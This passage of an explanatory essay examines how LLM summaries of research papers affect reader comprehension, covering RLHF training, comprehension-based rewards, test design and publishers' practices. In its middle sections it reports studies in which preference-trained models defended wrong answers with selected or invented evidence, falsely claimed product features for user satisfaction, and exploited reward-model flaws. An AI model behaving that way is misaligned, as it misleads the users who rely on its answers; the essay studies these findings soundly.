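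The main danger for someone screening papers is that the summary leaves out one they need. Before the user study, three of the researchers checked ten of GPT-4o mini's summaries and judged only five fully correct. The faults included missing search results and guesses about how a study related to the query. This search engine still showed the full list of results below the summary, so readers could check for omissions, which they can't do with a chatbot that gives only a synthesis.

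The effort argument is most convincing when the reader is learning a field. *AI Meets the Classroom* (2024) found that programming students who asked an LLM for solutions to practice exercises covered more topics but understood each one less. Students with access to an LLM also overestimated how much they had learned. A new doctoral student who can read forty summaries or four papers in the same week faces a similar choice. The summaries are better for finding out what the field contains, but the student will learn more about how its researchers measure things and argue by reading the papers. Melumad similarly recommends LLMs for quick factual answers but not as the only source for deep knowledge.

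Someone who acts on a result, such as a doctor prescribing a drug, needs the details that summaries tend to drop or get wrong. Human-written summaries can also get details wrong. Science News Explores reports that LLM users were less likely to adopt the advice, but according to Melumad and Yun's abstract, it was the people who received the advice who were less likely to adopt it. A teacher who planned a lesson around the article would repeat this mistake, but could catch it by reading one sentence of the abstract.

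Reading the original paper is less of a safeguard for patients. Most can't judge whether a trial's methods were sound, and one trial is rarely enough to settle a treatment decision. A good summary of a systematic review, followed by a conversation with a doctor, would usually help them more than the full text of a single study.

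## Training, testing and publishing summaries for comprehension

Developers have mostly trained language models to write summaries that people prefer to other summaries, because preferences are quick to collect. Very few have trained a model on how well readers can answer questions about a paper after reading its summary, and publishers seldom test this before putting LLM summaries beside their papers.

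### From people's choices to a reward

The method that most developers build on comes from OpenAI, where Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained models to summarise posts from the website Reddit. Researchers call it reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. It has three steps:

1. People read a post and two summaries of it, and choose the better summary. OpenAI released nearly 65,000 of these comparisons.
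2. A reward model, which takes a post and a summary and outputs a single number r, learns to predict the choices.
3. The language model writes new summaries, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm called PPO adjusts the language model so that high-scoring summaries become more likely.

The reward model turns two scores into a prediction with

P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

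The prediction depends only on the gap between the two scores. If the scores are equal, the model predicts an even split. With a gap of 1, it predicts that 73% of people will choose the higher-scoring summary, and with a gap of 2, 88%. Training minimizes the average of −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over all the comparisons.

A language model that only maximises r will eventually produce texts that the reward model scores highly and people dislike. Stiennon and colleagues therefore subtracted a penalty for moving away from the model they had started with:

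R = r(x, y) − β × log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x))

Here x is the post, y is the summary, π is the probability the model in training gives that summary, π₀ is the probability the starting model gives it, and β sets the size of the penalty. As the penalty weakened, people liked the summaries more at first and then less, until the reward model gave higher scores to the summaries people liked less.

With a suitable penalty, the method trained a fairly small model whose summaries people preferred to the posters' own 61% of the time. For a model ten times larger that had only learned to imitate human summaries, the figure was 43%. A larger model trained on preferences was still preferred about 65% of the time after the researchers adjusted for its longer summaries.

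But the formulas don't account for what a reader can answer later. In the imaginary trial of evening walks, 60% of people who saw both summaries preferred A, which corresponds to a reward gap of ln(0.6 / 0.4), or 0.41, in A's favour. Training on those choices would produce more summaries like A, even though far fewer of A's readers than B's knew whether the walkers slept longer in total.

OpenAI's labellers were better placed than those imaginary readers because they could see the original post. The researchers wanted them to judge how faithfully a summary would convey the post to someone who could read only the summary. That is close to judging comprehension, and the trained models improved most on coverage of the important information. But the labellers were guessing what another person would understand, and someone who has just read the post can fill a gap in the summary without noticing.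 Reddit posts also need much less explaining than research papers. The reward model was more biased towards longer summaries than people were. When an edit improved a summary by shortening it, people preferred the edited version 76% of the time, while the larger reward model scored it higher only 63% of the time.

Since 2020, developers have changed how they use preferences more than what the preferences measure. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) describes a shift from PPO to direct preference optimisation, which makes the chosen text more likely relative to the rejected one without using a separate reward model. AI models also do some of the labelling. *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026) includes a prompt for a model to judge summaries on coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality, the same four properties that OpenAI's labellers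 rated. Under the prompt, a summary is coherent if it is "easy to understand when read on its own", but the AI labeller decides this without any test of readers' understanding.

### More approval without more correct answers

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that preference training can amplify labellers' biases, including a liking for long answers and for answers that agree with them. The best experiment on whether this training can also mislead people is about question answering. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) had a small Llama 2 model choose between two answers to a question about a passage and argue for its choice. The passages were roughly 5,000 tokens, nearly the length of a short research paper. People then had three minutes to decide which answer was right, with the passage in front of them and a bonus for getting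 it right.

The researchers compared the model before and after training with a reward model based on ordinary chatbot users' preferences. People approved of its answers 9.4 percentage points more often after training, but the answers were hardly more likely to be correct. On questions the model got wrong both times, people accepted the wrong answer 47% of the time before training and 70% after. The trained model was better at defending its mistakes, for instance by selecting evidence from the passage that supported its answer or by inventing evidence.

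Those judges had the source but too little time to read it. Users in *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) had almost no way to check what an AI shopping assistant told them about products, because they could see only the prices for themselves. The researchers trained the assistant, Llama 3 8B, another small model, for users' immediate satisfaction. When it had no information about a feature that the user wanted, it claimed the product had the feature 21% of the time before training and 85% afterwards. When it had information that the feature was missing or unsuitable, the share of false claims rose from 12% to 68%. The model's probability estimates suggested that it could still identify the facts almost as well as before but had mostly stopped reporting them.

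Neither experiment used summaries, and both used small, old models, so the numbers don't carry over. But as in those experiments, it matters whether the person approving the text can check it. A labeller who has read the whole paper can mark down a summary for omitting a side effect, but a chatbot user who clicks thumbs-up after reading only the summary can't, and may even prefer a version that leaves the side effect out.

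### Rewarding answers to questions

The obvious alternative is to reward a summary for the questions that someone can answer after reading it. Jeong, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2026), in *MaxIM*, did this with research papers, although they were building a memory for AI agents and not a tool for human readers. Their system reads a paper in pieces of 500 tokens and rewrites a summary of at most 500 tokens after each piece. A second model then answers five multiple-choice questions about the paper from the final summary alone. It scores 1 for a right answer, 0 for choosing "insufficient information" and −1/3 for a wrong answer, so blind guessing among the four real options averages zero:

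¼ × 1 + ¾ × (−⅓) = 0

Summaries from a model given only instructions scored 31.3% on 338 papers not used in training. Training on the final score alone raised this to 54.4%. The full method, which also rewards each update for keeping useful information and staying close to the text the model has just processed, reached 66.4%. The trained model never had access to the test questions, so this result is fairer than ReLay's, where the prompt included the questions.

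Almost all of the improvement came from the summaries containing more of the information needed to answer the questions. The answering model chose "insufficient information" for 68% of questions before training and 32% afterwards, and the scoring rule implies that it answered only about 1% wrongly both times. The untrained model scored 64.3%, nearly as high as the trained one, when it could write 2,000 tokens instead of 500. Training therefore taught the model which details to keep when space was short, which is much of a summariser's job. The summaries also became slightly less accurate, with the share of claims that contradicted the paper rising from 0.5% to 1.1%.

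But a model that answers the questions doesn't need "fibrosis" explained. Training a summariser on rewards from such a model doesn't encourage it to define terms, and may teach it to replace definitions with more facts. People could find the resulting summaries harder to understand than ordinary ones, and Jeong and colleagues didn't test the summaries on people.

*Learning to Summarize by Learning to Quiz* (Wang, Wu et al., 2025) uses questions while the model is writing instead of during training. One group of AI agents drafts a summary and another writes a 30-question quiz on the document. An "examinee" agent takes the quiz using only the summary, and the writers revise until the examinee and the reviewer agents find no more problems or the system reaches its limit on rounds of revision. A publisher could use this method with any existing model. The summary may end up fitted to its own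 quiz, though, so a fair test would need questions that none of the agents had seen. Wang and colleagues tested the system on long documents such as books and government reports, not on research papers.

#### Simulating a reader who forgets

Soós, Jiang and Wu (2026), in *KnowledgeGain*, come closest to training for human comprehension. They score a science news article by how many more questions people can answer after reading it than before. If people get 20% right beforehand and 80% afterwards, the gain is 60 points. To compare readers who start with different knowledge, the researchers also divide the gain by the room for improvement:

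g = (after − before) / (1 − before) = 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75

Thirty science and engineering undergraduates answered six questions on each of 30 papers, before and after reading the abstract, a news article or a social media post. The questions ranged from true-or-false facts to inferences, and each had an "I do not know" option. News articles and abstracts produced similar gains, and the posts produced much smaller ones.

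Testing every draft on students would be too expensive, so Soós and colleagues built a simulated reader. A language model simply told to act like a student does so poorly, because it answers almost every question correctly and never chooses "I don't know." Their version first answers from background knowledge, then reads the article, writes a short memory of it and answers again from that memory alone. It also gives a probability for each option, including not knowing, and the researchers adjusted it until its pattern of answers resembled the students'. They then used it to choose among candidate articles. In a second study, people who read the chosen articles answered more questions correctly than people who read articles from a strong standard method.

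This is encouraging because the final judges were people. But the simulated reader still has too much prior knowledge, and it imitates undergraduates in technical subjects, who may understand an article that would confuse a 60-year-old patient. The researchers also wrote the questions from abstracts, so an article gets no credit for including a caveat that appears only in the full paper.

Developers could use a reader like this without retraining anything. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes "best-of-N" selection, in which a model writes N candidate answers and the system returns the one with the highest reward. Replacing that reward with a comprehension score would be a small software change. *Simulation-based Optimization for Augmented Reading* (2026) proposes the broader step of using simulated readers' comprehension, effort and time to adjust how text appears on screen. Research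 on students might improve these simulations. In *Language Bottleneck Models for Qualitative Knowledge State Modeling* (2025), training rewards one model for describing a student's past answers well enough for another model to predict the student's other answers.

Whichever method a developer uses, a model optimized heavily enough for a simulated reader will learn that reader's quirks, just as Stiennon and colleagues' models learned the faults of their reward model, so the final test has to use human readers.

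### A test before release

Many researchers still don't test whether readers understand the summaries. *Abstracts or full text?* (October 2026) ranks systems for summarising biomedical papers by eleven equally weighted automatic metrics. Four measure similarity to a reference summary, four are readability formulas and three measure factual consistency, so short words and sentences count for more than getting the facts right.

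A useful test would begin with questions about what a reader most needs to know, written by people who have read the full paper but none of the summaries. At least two people should write questions independently, because ReLay's annotators agreed so little. The questions should cover limits and harms as well as the main finding. For the imaginary paper on alcohol and mice, one question might be what the study found about people who have stopped drinking. The right answer is that it didn't study people, and anyone who had read "A new drug reduces relapse" would probably get it wrong.

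Every question should offer "I don't know" as an answer, to distinguish readers with no opinion from those with a false one. Readers should also state their confidence in each answer, so that the publisher can see whether a summary leaves them confident in wrong answers.

One group would read the LLM summary, a second a good human summary, a third the abstract, and a fourth nothing. Soós and colleagues did not need a group that read nothing because they tested people before they read the text, but readers who see the questions first know what to look for.

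Most readers should answer half of the questions right after reading and the other half a week later, both times without seeing the text. The questions are split because answering a question helps people remember the answer. If patients will keep the summary and reread it, the publisher should add a group that can look at the summary while answering.

#### How many readers

Suppose readers of the human summary get 70% of questions right, and a publisher will accept an LLM summary only if the test can rule out a loss of five percentage points. If each reader answers one question, the number needed in each group is

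n = 2p(1 − p)(1.96 + 0.84)² / Δ²

where p is the accuracy, 0.7, and Δ is the largest acceptable loss, 0.05. The 1.96 comes from requiring the whole 95% confidence interval to lie above a five-point loss. The 0.84 gives the test 80% power, meaning that it will succeed four times out of five if the two summaries are in fact equally good. So

n = 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 × 7.84 / 0.0025 ≈ 1,300

Accepting a loss of up to ten points would cut this to about 330, which is one reason why researchers choose wide margins.

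Asking each person more questions helps, but ten answers from one person carry less information than ten answers from ten people, because a good reader tends to get them all right. If the correlation between one person's answers is ρ, asking k questions multiplies the number of readers needed by

(1 + (k − 1)ρ) / k

With ten questions and a correlation of 0.2, that is 0.28, and about 370 readers per group would be enough.

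The publisher also needs to test many papers. The calculation so far allows a standard error of 5 / 2.8, or about 1.8 points. Suppose the effect of using an LLM varies between papers with a standard deviation of ten points, the invented figure used earlier for Cochrane reviews. With 32 papers, that variation alone would produce a standard error of about 1.8 points, however many people took part. With 64 papers, the test would need about twice as many readers as calculated so far, or about 720 per group.

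A test that size isn't expensive. Chan and colleagues paid their readers $8 an hour, and six abstracts with their summaries and questions took an average of 88 minutes, so each text cost about $2. Four groups of 720 would cost less than $6,000 for the first session. Writing good questions for 64 papers would probably cost more than that. The publisher would also have to recruit extra people because some won't come back after a week, and it would have to repeat the test when it changes the model or the prompt.

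### What publishers and search services do now

Google Scholar introduced LLM summaries in August 2026. Google Scholar's *Quick Read* (2026) describes a link beside search results that opens a short account of how a paper bears on the user's query. The summary starts with an overview, followed by sections on what the paper says about the question ("Answers"), the relevant methods ("Approach") and caveats ("Considerations"). The link appears only for papers in English that the user has access to. The announcement reports no comprehension test, although Google had tested its Simplify feature on more than 4,500 people.

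The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society for computer scientists, had a harder time with its summaries. According to the University of Latvia Library's *ACM Digital Library AI Summary and AI Podcasts*, the ACM Digital Library offers summaries of up to 100 words in search results and up to 400 words on a paper's own page, for nearly everything ACM has published in the past five years. In December 2025, the website began to show the summary by default, and readers had to click on a tab to see the authors' abstract. Authors objected loudly, some because they had found subtle errors in the summaries of their own papers.

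Nelson (2026), in *If LLMs can write abstracts, what's our job?*, calls the change "a terrible idea". Nelson sits on the library's advisory board, which had not heard about it in advance. ACM soon restored the abstract as the default and labelled each summary as AI-generated, with the date. In March 2026, *SciSummary Partners with ACM to Bring AI Summarization to 300,000+ Research Papers* (Heckel, 2026) announced that the company SciSummary had become ACM's default supplier of summaries. Heckel describes the summaries as accurate and readable, but neither ACM nor SciSummary appears to have published a comprehension test.

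Nelson suspects that authors judge these summaries by the paper they know best, where they notice every small error, but would welcome a summary from a field they don't know. That is probably right. Neither authors' nor outsiders' reactions show how much a reader learns, since authors may be too harsh on a summary that would help an outsider, and outsiders may be too trusting because they can't see the errors.

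The preprint server bioRxiv began offering summaries on request in late 2023. For one paper that Nelson looked up, the "General" summary had 88 words, the "Expert" summary 107 and the original abstract 219. Strayer University's library offers AI-generated highlights of articles, but Ivory tells students in *Is there a bulleted overview of the library resources in my search?* that these "do not replace abstracts" and shouldn't be cited. Neither account mentions a test of readers' comprehension.

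Cochrane's policy is to publish a plain language summary with every review, usually written by the review's researchers using a template designed for human writers. These are the best-tested summaries, because several comprehension experiments have used them as the comparison text, but they are still hard to read. Šuto Pavičić and colleagues found that Cochrane's cancer summaries typically required 13 years of education by one readability formula, while the American Medical Association recommends writing health information for the sixth grade. ChatGPT reduced this to about eight years without changing whether a review's conclusion was positive, negative or uncertain. The researchers didn't test readers, but Devane and colleagues' trial suggests that people understand checked LLM versions of Cochrane summaries about as well as the human-written ones.

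Some journals require authors to supply a lay summary, and EU law requires one for clinical trial results. The journal *Cancers* asks for one paragraph of at most 150 words on why the authors did the research, what they hoped to achieve and how the findings may affect the research community. It doesn't ask for the study's limitations, which a patient would need to know about.

*Using ChatGPT-4 for Lay Summarization in Prostate Cancer Research* compared 204 author-written summaries from a journal with ChatGPT's. It rated 79% of ChatGPT's summaries as high quality when the model had a detailed prompt, but only 5% of the authors'. The test favored ChatGPT, because a high-quality summary needed a minimum Flesch readability score and the prompt told ChatGPT to aim for the highest score it could. A high-quality summary also needed at least 120 words, a minimum that doesn't appear in the version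 of the journal's instructions included in the prompt. Two specialists who didn't know who had written each summary rated ChatGPT's as slightly more accurate than the authors'. No lay readers took part, so it's unclear whether patients learn more from either version.

### Choosing what to build in

Adding background is probably the most useful change for lay readers, but it is also where models are most likely to add claims that nobody can trace to a source. A publisher could reduce this risk by having experts write reusable explanations of common terms and methods, such as what a placebo is, for the model to insert.

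Google Scholar puts its caveats in the last of three sections, which hurried readers may never reach. A serious limitation is better placed in the sentence that reports the finding. For example, "In male mice, the drug halved lever-pressing for alcohol" takes no longer to read than a claim about relapse, and anyone who reads the finding also learns that it comes from mice. Less important caveats can go at the end.

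Linking each claim in a summary to the passage that supports it takes little effort and is worthwhile. Few readers click on the links, so they mainly help editors, who can check a summary much faster with them.

Expert editing catches errors that readers can't. Yale already has an author approve each paper's summary, and Nelson wants ACM to let authors edit the summaries of their own papers, as people edit Wikipedia. That would spread the work over thousands of people, though it wouldn't help with older papers whose authors ACM can no longer reach. An author's approval shows only that a summary is faithful, not that it explains enough, so a publisher should have an outsider read it too.

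Personalised summaries have some promising evidence behind them, but nobody can edit or test a summary that is generated for one reader within seconds of the request. Two or three fixed versions for different audiences would capture some of the benefit, and a publisher could check each of them. Nelson makes a similar suggestion, and points out that a summary as long and complex as the abstract may be the least useful kind, since the authors have already written one. An LLM could add something by writing for high school students, which computer scientists rarely do.

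### When an imperfect summary is worth publishing

Taking this much care is expensive. At 165 minutes per summary, a medical writer would need more than 400 years of full-time work to summarise ACM's 300,000 papers by hand. Nobody is going to pay for that, so for most of these papers the choice is between an imperfect LLM summary and the abstract alone.

Whether readers would be better off depends on how often the summaries mislead and how much harm that does. Let e be the share of summaries that seriously mislead, g the average benefit to someone who reads a sound one instead of the abstract, and h the average harm to someone who reads a misleading one. Publishing helps on balance if

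(1 − e) × g > e × h

If a misleading summary does ten times as much harm as a sound one does good, publishing summaries is worthwhile as long as fewer than one in eleven is misleading. If it does a hundred times as much harm, the limit is about one in a hundred.

For a paper on database software, h is small, because a misled reader will probably just waste an afternoon. An automatic summary with a clear label and a link to the paper seems reasonable there, even without an editor. For a trial of a cancer drug, h could be very large, so an expert should check every summary before patients see it. The cost argument is also weaker for such trials, because far fewer papers bear directly on a patient's decision, and a publisher can afford to have people edit those.

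The argument also assumes that g is positive, meaning that people understand more from the LLM's summary than from the abstract. Hardly anyone has measured this for whole summaries of research papers, and a publisher with 300,000 of them online could find out by running a small trial.
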